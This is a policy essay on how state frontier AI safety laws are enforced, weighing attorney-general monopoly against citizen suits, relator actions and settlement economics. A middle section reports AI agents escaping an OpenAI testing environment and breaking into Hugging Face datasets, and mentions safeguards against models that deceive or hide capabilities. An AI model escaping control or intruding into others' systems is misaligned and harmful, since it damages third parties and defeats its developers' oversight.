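# Enforcing frontier AI laws: designs between attorney-general monopoly and open citizen suits

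## How frontier AI safety laws are enforced now

A frontier AI safety law places safety duties on the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. California has SB 53, New York has the RAISE Act and Illinois has SB 315. All three legislatures gave enforcement to the attorney general, the state's elected lawyer, who can sue companies on the public's behalf. A resident who believes a company has broken one of these laws can write to the attorney general, but can do little else under the statute itself.

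An attorney general or agency that enforces a law is a public enforcer, and a rule that only the attorney general may sue is an attorney-general monopoly. At the other extreme, some laws let any member of the public sue a violator, an approach most familiar from American environmental regulation. Legislators have also created many arrangements between the two, some of them centuries old, in which private persons start or prompt a case and officials keep some control over it. Whether any of these would suit frontier AI depends on what the AI laws require and how the monopoly has worked so far.

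### What the three laws require

SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and keeps its heavier duties for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company above these thresholds is a frontier developer. The company, rather than the state, decides how to make its models safe. It must publish a safety framework that explains how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and then follow it. According to the summary in Nolan (2026), *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, catastrophic risk concerns incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The company must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic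 risk or its compliance with the framework.

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. Its first print, the New York State Senate's *A. 6453*, would have required a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year, show the attorney general an unredacted copy of its safety protocol on request, and disclose a safety incident within 72 hours. It would also have barred the developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. SB 53 has no duty of this kind. A court enforcing the ban would have had to judge the risk itself, whereas a court in California mostly has to compare a company's conduct with the company's own document. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is closer to California's law but keeps the 72-hour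 deadline.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. According to the bill tracker LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, it requires companies to publish a framework and update it annually, report critical safety incidents, summarize the risks from their internal use of their own models, and undergo a yearly audit by an independent third party. The bill also exempts some of the resulting information from the state's Freedom of Information Act. That is understandable, since an audit of a company's cybersecurity could help an attacker, but it means outsiders will see less than the state does.

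Most violations of these laws would be procedural or reporting failures, as when a company skips a test that its framework promised, files an incident report late, or overstates the strength of its safeguards. Such a breach may matter a great deal, but it will usually have injured no one in particular when it happens. Ordinary civil litigation relies on an injured person with a reason to sue. When a breach comes before the disaster the law aims to prevent, no such person exists yet, so whether anyone sues depends on who else the law allows to sue.

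### Who may sue, and for how much

California has the simplest enforcement clause. A frontier developer that fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a forbidden statement or departs from its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The action can be "brought only by the Attorney General". For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it is a far smaller share. Because the cap applies per violation, a developer's total exposure depends on how a court counts violations. A company that released a model without a promised safeguard and left it on the market for six months might have committed one violation or many.

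The first version of New York's bill capped penalties at 5 percent of the total computing cost of a developer's frontier models for a first violation and 15 percent for a later one. Since the bill covered only companies that had spent more than $100 million on training such models, the lowest possible caps were about $5 million and $15 million, and they would have risen with every new model. The signed law caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Illinois also provides for civil penalties.

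The three texts treat private suits more differently than their common result suggests. A private right of action is a statutory right of private persons to sue over a violation. Legislatures usually grant one explicitly, but courts have at times found one in a silent statute, reasoning that the legislature must have wanted the people it was protecting to have a remedy. The first New York print provided that the attorney general "may bring a civil action" and said no more, so a private plaintiff could have tried to argue for an implied right to sue. The word "only" in California's text rules out that argument for the penalty. The Illinois bill goes further and expressly disclaims private suits; in LegiScan's summary, it "clarifies that no private right of action is created".

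That disclaimer was added by amendment, as was nearly everything else in SB 315. The bill dates from January 2025 and still carries the title "Business-Tech", which Illinois legislators use for placeholder bills. It sat idle for about a year. Senator Mary Edly-Allen then filed four floor amendments in May 2026. The Senate adopted all four on May 21 and passed the bill the same day by 52 votes to 5, and the House passed it on May 27 by 110 to 0. Since no one in the House voted against it, the bill had presumably dropped whatever its opponents feared most. A reasonable guess is that this included private suits, though the votes cannot prove it.

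The New York drafters gave remedies to only one group, employees. Under the first print, a worker who suffered retaliation for reporting a danger could ask a court for an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something. The attorney general could also recover up to $10,000 per employee, which would go to the worker who had suffered the retaliation. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. These clauses cover retaliation and leave enforcement against the underlying breach to the attorney general.

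How well an attorney-general monopoly works depends on the attorney general's office. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) describes California Attorney General Rob Bonta's plan to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to enforce the state's new AI laws. California's statute is also the only one of the three to have been in force during 2026, so the evidence on how the monopoly works comes from there. So far, that evidence consists mainly of two episodes.

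### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity under the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework calls for special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release. The group argued that OpenAI had therefore violated SB 53, which requires a company to follow its own framework.

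Nolan reports in *Fortune* that OpenAI said the Midas Project had misread the framework. According to the company, the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability of a model to work independently over long periods, and GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report released with the model. A spokesperson said the company was confident that it complied with frontier safety laws, including SB 53.

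This exchange mixes two disputes, the first of which is about what the framework means. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project's fallback position was that even if the text was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The fallback seems the stronger argument, because a duty to follow a rule does not constrain a company much if the company can settle the meaning of its own rule in the document that announces the product. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. Whether a judge would treat a safety framework the same way is an open question, and a lawsuit would be the obvious way to find out.

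The other dispute is about whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI concluded that it did not, based on proxy evaluations and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure that ability. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. An outside group like the Midas Project can cite public benchmarks, but it cannot see the proxy evaluations in full or question the people who interpreted them.

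Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 only requires a company to adopt a plan of its choice, change it as needed, and not violate it or lie about it. The attorney general's office told *Fortune* that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI, but could not comment on possible investigations, even to confirm or deny that one existed.

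There are decent reasons for that refusal. Announcing an investigation can damage a company that turns out to have done nothing wrong, and can prompt a guilty one to be careful with its documents. But someone who files a serious allegation under SB 53 cannot tell whether it is being investigated or was never read, and the statute gives them no right to ask a court. OpenAI's reading of its framework also stands unless the attorney general decides to litigate, and other frontier developers with loosely worded frameworks may conclude that their own readings will go unchallenged too.

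### California's suit against OpenAI

Nine months later California did sue OpenAI, over a different event. In July 2026 AI agents, software systems that use AI models to carry out tasks with little human direction, got out of an OpenAI testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), citing the state's filing, reports that about 700 agents were involved and that the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face reported that the agents had reached five customer datasets. The state says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days afterwards.

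Bonta opened a formal investigation in September. On September 30, he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or answers, which the California Department of Justice announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on November 16, 47 days after the subpoena.

The cover of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance section of the Civil Code, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and private persons can also use it, within limits. The Civil Code section lets public officials abate a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. According to IBTimes UK's *California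 Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state alleges under the first law that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and that it allowed its agents to enter other people's systems without authorisation. Under the second, the state argues that the damage unsafe testing could do to companies, government bodies and people online outweighs any benefit to society.

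SB 53 could still matter to the first claim, because California courts let a plaintiff prove an "unlawful" practice by showing a breach of another statute. The complaint's introduction alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is very close to alleging a violation of SB 53. Still, the state's first big case against a frontier developer leads with two older, more general laws. Xinhua, IBTimes UK and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* do not mention SB 53 in their accounts of the claims.

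One likely reason is the difference in remedies. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests models, pay restitution and surrender profits from the alleged violations. SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for a civil penalty, while the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance provision allow court orders. The Unfair Competition Law's penalty is smaller than SB 53's, at $2,500 per violation for each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the total would be $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single breach. A court might well count differently, for instance by the number of people a statement misled.

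The facts also don't fit SB 53 neatly. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. An intrusion that physically hurt nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage would have to qualify under another part of the definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Bonta's lawyers could perhaps have proved that, but the older laws don't require them to.

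The complaint accuses OpenAI of having "thwarted" the attorney general's investigation by refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The state says the company answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications that described selected incidents in general terms. On the day it sued, the office said it still did not know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI had not answered its "detailed questions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. OpenAI did admit to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing; it had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. As IBTimes UK points out, the figure of 80 is the company's own count of losses of control, not a count of confirmed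 cyberattacks.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would keep doing so. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he said that since July OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for spotting agents that act against the company's instructions. When the subpoena arrived, he had said that OpenAI would provide information about the incident and its response. These statements do not answer the specific charge about redactions and recycled blog posts. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

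The case is some evidence for leaving enforcement to the attorney general alone. Bonta sued one of the most valuable companies in his state about four months after the attack. AI investment was then helping to turn California's budget deficit into a surplus, and half of that investment was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, the *Los Angeles Times* reports. An official controlled by the industry would not have sued. By the Associated Press' count, at least eight states had already sued OpenAI over harm that they attribute to ChatGPT.

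The case is weaker evidence that the monopoly will make SB 53 work. The victim discovered the breach, and it was front-page news before the state opened its formal investigation. SB 53 is meant to secure precautions, and the allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex concerned a missing precaution, with no victim and no headlines outside the trade press. The gap between 27 and 80 incidents complicates the arguments both for and against private suits. The state can learn things the public cannot, and a private plaintiff would have drafted a complaint knowing of about a third as many incidents as the attorney general. But even with subpoena power, the attorney general's office was still complaining seven weeks on that the company was holding back. It ended its announcement by asking anyone with relevant information to come forward.

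### The opposite pole, and the ground between

Some legislators and advocates have proposed ending the attorney general's monopoly on enforcement. HF 4532, a Minnesota House bill, would let private people sue, as would a model liability bill from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Letting private people sue can mean two very different things, however, and arguments about AI enforcement often conflate them.

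A suit for damages compensates the plaintiff for its own loss. Hugging Face, for example, might sue OpenAI for the cost of cleaning up after the July intrusion, and would have to show what the intrusion cost and that OpenAI was legally responsible for it. The possibility of having to pay for what its models do gives a developer a reason to be careful. But a suit for damages comes after the harm, so it can't address a skipped test that hurt no one.

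A citizen suit is a private suit that enforces a law for the public, in which the plaintiff need not prove a compensable loss. The federal Clean Air Act, for example, lets "any person" sue a polluter who violates an emission limit. A similar provision in SB 53 would have let the Midas Project argue its reading of the Preparedness Framework before a judge in February 2026. Two other rules determine how useful this right is. Standing is the stake that a person must show before a court will hear the case. Federal courts require a concrete injury even where Congress has allowed anyone to sue, while state courts are often less strict. Fee shifting makes a losing defendant pay the winning plaintiff's lawyers. Without it, few people would spend years in court to enforce a law that awards them no money.

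The standard objection to citizen suits is that people will abuse them, suing or threatening to sue to get a settlement, cause delay or obtain secrets rather than to serve the law's purpose. Secrets are a particular concern with frontier developers, because the evidence in a case about a safety framework would include internal test results and security details that competitors and hostile governments would want. A rival could also fund a suit to slow down a release. These worries are reasons to control who can sue and what they can win, and legislators elsewhere have found several ways to do that without leaving every decision to one official.

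One design lets a private person, called a relator, sue in the government's name, but only if the attorney general consents before filing, which is called leave to sue. In a qui tam suit, the relator can file without consent to recover money owed to the government and keep a share of it, though the government may take over the case or move to dismiss it. Petition systems leave the lawsuit with the public enforcer but require it to grant a petition or give reasons for refusing. Some add a court backstop, which lets the petitioner go to a judge if the enforcer refuses or doesn't respond. A whistleblower reward is a share of a penalty that the state pays to the person whose information led to it, who otherwise has no part in the case. The last design lets private plaintiffs sue, but only for an injunction, so they can make a company keep its commitments but have no prospect of a payout.

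## Why public enforcers sue too little and private plaintiffs too much

Legislators choosing among these designs have to guard against public enforcers who ignore serious breaches and private plaintiffs who bring suits that benefit themselves but cost society more than they are worth. Economists and legal scholars have studied both problems since the 1970s, mostly in tax, antitrust and pollution law. Much, but not all, of their reasoning applies to frontier AI.

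### Why a public enforcer may not sue

The simplest reason public enforcers sue too little is lack of money. Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, observed that legislatures give enforcement agencies much less than a profit-seeking business would spend on the same work. Their example was the Internal Revenue Service, which had repeatedly failed to get more enforcement funding despite telling Congress that it would bring in far more tax than it cost. Legislatures have even less financial reason to fund enforcement of a safety law, since litigating over one missed safeguard against a company with billions in revenue might well cost the state more than SB 53's maximum penalty.

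There are few frontier AI companies to watch, so Ball (2025) thinks, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, that the law can keep track of them without a massive increase in the state's capacity. Enforcers are more likely to lack people who can read a safety evaluation and judge its quality. Accounts of the New York law differ on which office will need those people. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) names the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, rather than the attorney general.

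Politics also discourages public enforcers from suing. The voters who elect attorneys general notice suits that follow disasters but rarely those that prevent them, so suing over a skipped test earns little credit and may antagonize a large employer or donor. At worst, an enforcer is captured and comes to serve the industry it polices, perhaps because it relies on the companies for information or because its lawyers hope to work for them later. Officials may also decline to enforce a law because they dislike it. *Private Enforcement in Administrative Courts* (Sant'Ambrogio 2019) argues that presidential administrations increasingly use their control over enforcement to roll back statutes that they cannot get Congress to repeal. An attorney general who thought SB 53 a mistake could similarly weaken it without a vote of the legislature. Electoral incentives can also produce too many suits,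 since an ambitious official may see an advantage in suing an unpopular company.

Landes and Posner noted that the victim of a car accident or a broken contract usually knows who is responsible, which helps explain why governments leave those disputes to private suits. Offenses that people can conceal need investigators, and most breaches of a safety framework happen inside a company and are easy to conceal.

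Some refusals to sue are justified, though. Legislators cannot foresee every case, so they write rules that forbid more than they intend, and a sensible enforcer lets some violations go. Landes and Posner gave the examples of police who overlook minor traffic offenses and inspectors who ignore building-code provisions that would stop construction in cities. An attorney general who declined to sue over an incident report filed an hour late would be doing the same. But outsiders can't distinguish this leniency from neglect if the enforcer never explains its decisions.

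### Why private plaintiffs may sue too much

The economists Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed letting private firms investigate offenses, prosecute them and keep the entire fine. In a 1975 reply in the *Journal of Legal Studies*, Landes and Posner argued that such firms would enforce the law too much because of how fines work.

A fine's deterrent effect is roughly its size multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. In one illustration, a thief steals $10 and has a 1 percent chance of punishment, so a $1,000 fine makes the expected punishment equal to the gain. A $20 fine would deter equally if the state caught half of all thieves, but that would take far more investigators. A public enforcer can therefore save money by setting a high fine and catching few offenders. But if private firms keep the fines, each thief is worth $1,000 to them, and competing firms will keep spending until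 the average conviction costs them that much. The high fine then attracts more investigators instead of reducing the number needed. In the model, private enforcers catch more offenders than is best for society even when one firm has a monopoly, though a monopolist does so less than competing firms would.

Landes and Posner compared private enforcers with an ideal public one, and cautioned that a case for public enforcement would need a comparison with real agencies, which was much harder to make. Their result also disappears when nearly every offender is easy to identify, because the state then has no reason to inflate the fine. A developer that publishes no safety framework at all is easy to identify.

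Frontier AI laws also depart from the model because their penalties are small next to the harms they are meant to prevent. A private plaintiff who could collect SB 53's $1 million would therefore not be suing for an inflated reward. If private parties sued too much, the cause would more likely be the costs that a lawsuit imposes on the company.

Those costs are central to *The Fundamental Divergence Between the Private and the Social Motive to Use the Legal System* (Shavell 1997). A person deciding whether to sue compares their own costs with their own expected winnings. They ignore what the suit will cost the defendant and the courts, which leads to too many suits. They also ignore the suit's benefits to everyone else, mainly that it makes other companies more careful, which leads to too few. Either effect can be larger, so the theory does not establish that private plaintiffs always sue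 too much. Where the law offers them nothing, as with a breach that has injured nobody, they will sue too little. A legislature that adds a large award to correct this may cause too many suits.

The natural way to avoid too many private suits is to let the plaintiff keep only part of the penalty, but the defendant then pays more than the plaintiff receives. Landes and Posner warned that this difference could lead to bribery. If a plaintiff may keep a quarter of a $1 million penalty, for instance, both sides do better with a quiet payment of $500,000, and the state gets nothing. Any law that splits a penalty between the state and a private person therefore needs some control over settlements.

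### Letting the public enforcer decide

Whether private suits do more good than harm varies from one statute to the next. They can add to enforcement, compensate for an agency that shirks, and test new legal theories. They can also waste money or interfere with the agency's own plans, and nobody has to answer to voters for them. If a private group litigated the meaning of OpenAI's safety framework badly and lost, for example, it could leave the attorney general with an unhelpful precedent. In *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement*, Stephenson (2005) argued that the executive branch is better placed than Congress or the courts to judge when private suits would help, because it knows more about their effect on its enforcement strategy and can change its mind more easily. He proposed that Congress should often let the agency in charge of a law create private rights of action and set their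 limits.

He also wanted courts to presume that an ambiguous statute gives the agency this choice. He based that presumption on *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision that told courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, so the presumption has lost its legal basis. The first part of his proposal is unaffected, and a state legislature could still let the attorney general open certain violations of its AI law to private suits by published rule.

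Whether this would work depends on why the public enforcer was suing too little. An office that lacks money or specialists has good reason to invite help. An office that is captured, or that dislikes the law, will keep private plaintiffs out and do nothing itself. Stephenson deliberately left aside suits that force an agency to perform its duties, noting that letting agencies control those would be close to absurd. The same worry applies, less strongly, to his own proposal. The legal scholar Engstrom later examined how agencies behave as gatekeepers, which qui tam suits have tested in practice.

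### The dispute over private suits under AI laws

*Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation* (Goldberg and Hansen, 2025) makes the best-developed argument against private enforcement of AI laws. The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank associated with centrist Democrats, published it in October 2025. Goldberg and Hansen both practice at Shook Hardy & Bacon, a law firm known for defending companies, and Goldberg manages its Washington office. Such firms' clients have an interest in facing fewer lawsuits, which is a reason to check the paper's examples. Several of them hold up well.

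Goldberg and Hansen accept that injured people should be able to sue for compensation, and say that existing law already lets them. They object to suits by people who have lost nothing, brought by lawyers who keep a share of the penalties. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a federal law against unwanted calls and texts, lets a consumer recover up to $1,500 per message, with no cap on the total. Plaintiffs filed 2,788 cases under it in 2024, 67 percent more than the year before. Goldberg and Hansen also cite suits over small breaches of disability-access rules, many of them by repeat plaintiffs.

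Their main example is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which lets people "aggrieved" by a company's mishandling of fingerprints or face scans collect $1,000 or more per violation. In 2019 the state's supreme court held that a person could be aggrieved without suffering any harm. Plaintiffs brought 9 cases in the year before the ruling and 134 in the year after. The restaurant chain White Castle faced potential liability of $17 billion for scanning the fingerprints of 9,500 employees without the right disclosures. A study by Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, found that class members received $506 on average, while the lawyers received $11.5 million.

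Goldberg and Hansen argue that only state lawyers should enforce AI laws. They say the state investigates before it sues, whereas private lawyers "sue first and ask questions later". The state can also let off a company that fixes the problem. They cite California Attorney General Rob Bonta's statement that 75 percent of companies that received a notice from his office under the state's privacy law came into compliance.

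Most of this evidence concerns laws very unlike SB 53. In the telephone and biometric cases, the law set a fixed sum per violation, businesses committed the same small violation thousands of times, and class actions combined the claims. A frontier developer is likely to commit few breaches of its safety framework, and there is no class of consumers whose claims could be combined. Illinois amended its biometric law in 2024 so that repeated scans of one person count as a single violation, which suggests that a legislature can stop damages from multiplying without abolishing private suits. Goldberg and Hansen mainly consider AI bills that regulate automated decisions about jobs, insurance and health care. Their paper appeared a week after California enacted SB 53 and does not discuss it.

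Goldberg and Hansen wrote that state AI bills with private rights of action had failed, but the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) reports that Washington and Oregon now let consumers sue for actual damages from AI companions, chatbots that people use for company. Those laws are consistent with Goldberg and Hansen's distinction between compensation and punishment, though the prediction is now out of date. Colorado has replaced the AI law that they partly praised. According to *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), the attorney general enforces the new version and private persons cannot sue under it.

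Scholars who defend private enforcement argue that the attorney general may fail to enforce the law. Sant'Ambrogio concedes that public enforcement is more accountable and coherent, but he argues that private parties have knowledge an agency lacks, and that having several enforcers makes it harder for an industry or a political faction to capture the system. Most of his examples concern people whom a law benefits directly, such as participants in agency hearings. It is less clear what special knowledge a member of the public would bring to a dispute about an AI model's autonomy. His argument better fits a former employee or a specialist watchdog group.

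Goldberg and Hansen's argument is strongest on technical judgment. A private plaintiff in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, for example, would have had to sue before seeing OpenAI's full test results. The argument is weakest on how to divide enforcement between the state and private plaintiffs, because it lets only the state act when a safeguard is missing but nobody has been hurt. The disagreement is mainly about how far to trust the state to bring such cases.

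### How a weak suit gets a settlement

Much of the fear of private suits rests on the claim that companies pay to end weak cases. To see when that is true, suppose a private plaintiff sues a frontier developer over an alleged breach and has a 10 percent chance of winning $1 million in award and fees. Bringing the suit costs the plaintiff $50,000, and defending it costs the company $2 million. Both sides know the odds and care only about money.

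On average the plaintiff would win $100,000 at trial and spend $50,000, so any offer above $50,000 is better than going to court. The company expects to lose $100,000 and spend $2 million on its defense, so it is better off settling for anything below $2.1 million. If they settle halfway between those two figures, the company pays $1,075,000 to end a case it would win nine times out of ten.

In general, the settlement range runs from *pA* − *c* to *pA* + *d*, where *p* is the plaintiff's chance of winning, *A* is the award and fees, *c* is the plaintiff's cost and *d* is the company's cost. The company's defense bill makes up $2 million of the $2.1 million at the top. The top would be $2.05 million if the plaintiff's chance were 5 percent and $2.9 million if it were 90 percent, so a case eighteen times as likely to win raises the top by about two fifths. Merit has a much larger proportional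 effect on the bottom of the range, which rises from zero to $850,000.

Below 5 percent the plaintiff loses money by going through with the suit, so the company can refuse to settle, expecting the plaintiff to drop the case. Some plaintiffs file such cases anyway, hoping for an early payment; Shavell, in *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process*, discusses them as "negative value suits". A large developer may also refuse to settle because it expects more suits and does not want a reputation for paying. Small businesses can rarely afford to do that. But if a suit would expose a frontier developer's security details or delay a release, that loss adds to *d* and raises the ceiling further.

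Changing one rule at a time, with the other figures held fixed, gives the following results for the same weak suit.

| Rule | Plaintiff's expected gain from suing | Most the company would pay to settle |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | $50,000 | $2,100,000 |
| An official allows half of all suits at random (before the decision) | $25,000 | $1,050,000 |
| An official screens for merit (once a suit gets through) | $50,000 | $2,100,000 |
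| Winner's fees but no money award | −$45,000 | $2,005,000 |
| Losing plaintiff pays the company's legal costs | −$1,750,000 | $300,000 |

If an official consents to half of private suits at random, a threat to sue is worth half as much before the official decides, but it regains its full value once the official consents. Random consent also blocks strong suits as often as weak ones, so it halves private enforcement without improving the average quality of the remaining suits.

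Screening for merit improves the mix of suits that go forward. Suppose 20 of 100 proposed suits are strong and 80 are weak. Random consent to half would let through about 10 strong suits and 40 weak ones. An official who approved nine in ten of the strong suits and one in ten of the weak would let through 18 strong and 8 weak. But a weak suit that gets through is worth as much as it would be without screening, and perhaps more if a judge takes the official's consent as a good sign. The quality of the screening also depends on the official's knowledge, which may be limited in a dispute over a safety evaluation.

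Removing the money award but keeping the fee award stops plaintiffs from profiting from a judgment. Suppose $50,000 of the $1 million was for the plaintiff's fees, enough to cover the cost of suing. Without the other $950,000, the plaintiff's expected loss shrinks as the case gets stronger, from $45,000 at a 10 percent chance of winning to $5,000 at 90 percent. A group that cares about the law can bear a $5,000 loss fairly easily. The most the company would pay to settle hardly changes, however, because it still faces the defense bill. The change does not deter a plaintiff who wants delay rather than money, and one who wants money can still ask for it in a settlement unless the law forbids that or requires a judge to approve the terms.

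Making a losing plaintiff pay the company's costs has the most drastic effect. Becker and Stigler's proposal included such a rule. With these figures, suing is profitable only if the plaintiff has more than about a 68 percent chance of winning. That would stop nuisance suits, but also most cases that raise an unsettled question, such as the first case on how to read an ambiguous safety framework. A milder rule would make plaintiffs pay only when a judge finds the suit frivolous. Neither rule works against a plaintiff with no assets unless the court requires a deposit in advance.

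### Five tests

Five tests apply to any design between an attorney-general monopoly and open citizen suits. The first is detection, or whether the design reveals breaches that the public enforcer would otherwise miss. For frontier developers, that mostly means reaching people inside the company.

Willingness to act is whether a well-founded case goes ahead when the attorney general is short of money or would rather not pursue it. Expertise is whether the people who choose and argue the cases can obtain and judge technical evidence. Cost is what the state, the courts and the company spend, including on the defense of suits that fail.

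How well an enforcement system resists abuse depends on what someone can gain by bringing a weak suit, whether money, delay or access to secrets. Preventing abuse often conflicts with ensuring that enforcers are willing to act. Giving an official more power to stop bad suits makes it easier for a reluctant official to stop good ones, and letting private plaintiffs sue over the official's objection lets them bring bad cases too.

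## Private suits that need the attorney general's consent first

One way to stop people from abusing a right to sue is to make them get an official's consent before they file. English law did this for centuries through the relator action, which private persons used to protect public rights. California still uses a version of it for disputes over who may hold public office. In 2025 the state's attorney general also refused Elon Musk permission to sue OpenAI on behalf of the people of California.

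### The English relator action

The attorney general of England and Wales is a government minister and the Crown's chief lawyer. The common law gave this official the exclusive right to enforce public rights in the civil courts. People whose own property or legal rights were at stake could sue for themselves, but everyone else needed the attorney general's consent to sue in his name.

Samuel Silkin, attorney general in the 1970s, explained the arrangement to the House of Commons in a 1977 debate (UK Parliament, *HC Deb 27 January 1977 vol 924 cc1699-715*). The attorney general became the plaintiff in name, while the applicant, called the relator, ran the case subject to his general control. Silkin said that in deciding whether to consent he had to weigh the public interest as well as the applicant's chance of winning. Courts would normally assume that a case in the attorney general's name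 served the public, so his consent also helped the relator to win.

In *Matthew Campbell, R (on the application of) v His Majesty's Attorney General* (2025), High Court judges Chamberlain and Stuart-Smith trace the courts' refusal to review the attorney general's decisions about such suits back to the nineteenth century. They cite, among other examples, a 1902 case in which private bus operators, with the attorney general's backing, won an injunction that stopped London County Council from running its own bus service. The operators competed with the council and stood to gain, but their legal claim was also sound. In the House of Lords, the Lord Chancellor, the Earl of Halsbury, remarked that the decision to start such a suit was the attorney general's alone and outside any court's jurisdiction, though that question was not directly in dispute.

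### Gouriet and the unreviewable refusal

The best-known refusal came in January 1977. The Union of Post Office Workers had told its members to boycott mail to and from South Africa for a week in protest at that country's repression of trade unions. The Post Office planned to warn its staff that taking part would be a crime. John Gouriet, a campaigner, claimed no more interest in the matter than any other member of the public. On the Friday before the boycott, his solicitor asked Silkin for consent to seek an injunction against the union that afternoon, and Silkin refused.

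Gouriet sued in his own name anyway, and the Court of Appeal gave him an interim injunction. But two of its three judges held that they could not review Silkin's refusal; Lord Denning dissented. Gouriet dropped his challenge to the refusal before the case, *Gouriet v Union of Post Office Workers*, reached the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. The Lords had only to decide whether he could seek the injunction without consent, and they held that he could not.

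Several of them supported that answer by pointing out that courts could not review the refusal. Lord Fraser reasoned that a court that heard Gouriet after the attorney general had turned him down would be overruling the attorney general by implication. An attorney general who wrongly withheld consent would have made an error of political judgment, which was a matter for Parliament. Gouriet had abandoned the argument that the refusal could be reviewed, so these remarks did not strictly settle the question, but later courts have relied on them. In 1992 the Court of Appeal cited them when it refused to hear a challenge to an attorney general who would not enforce the Sunday trading laws.

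Parliament questioned Silkin, and he gave it the reasons he had declined to give the court. He said that nobody had yet tried an ordinary prosecution, which any citizen could normally start without his consent, and that an injunction might have inflamed the dispute and spread the disruption well beyond the South African mail. Conservative members accused him of using his discretion politically, and one suggested that he had held back because the union would retaliate. The suspicion was natural, since Silkin was a Labour minister and the trade unions funded his party. Four days later he denied that the union's power had influenced him, according to the transcript in UK Parliament's *HC Deb 31 January 1977 vol 925 cc23-5* (1977).

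Silkin's reasons are plausible, and he may well have been right. But the political remedy that Lord Fraser had in mind could get Gouriet an explanation without getting his case heard. Parliament heard Silkin's reasons only after the planned week of boycott had passed, and his opponents could do no more than argue with him.

### Australian doubts

Australia inherited the relator action, and lawyers there call the attorney-general's consent a fiat. In 1972 Tasmania's attorney-general, Mervyn Everett, resigned from the cabinet because his colleagues disagreed with him over whether to grant a fiat to a committee trying to save Lake Pedder from a hydroelectric scheme.

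Someone who has standing doesn't need a fiat, so narrow rules on standing give the attorney-general more power over who gets into court. The Australian Law Reform Commission, an official advisory body, has twice proposed widening those rules. Its 1985 report, *Standing in Public Interest Litigation*, found them confused and restrictive, and proposed denying standing to people whose interest in a case was "deliberately meddlesome" or too slight. A later report, *Beyond the Doorkeeper*, called for broader standing in cases with a public element.

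Under the ALRC's approach, a judge rather than a politician would turn away meddlers. But by then the defendant would already have hired lawyers to answer the suit, and based on the settlement arithmetic in the previous section, much of a weak suit's value to the plaintiff seems to come from that expense.

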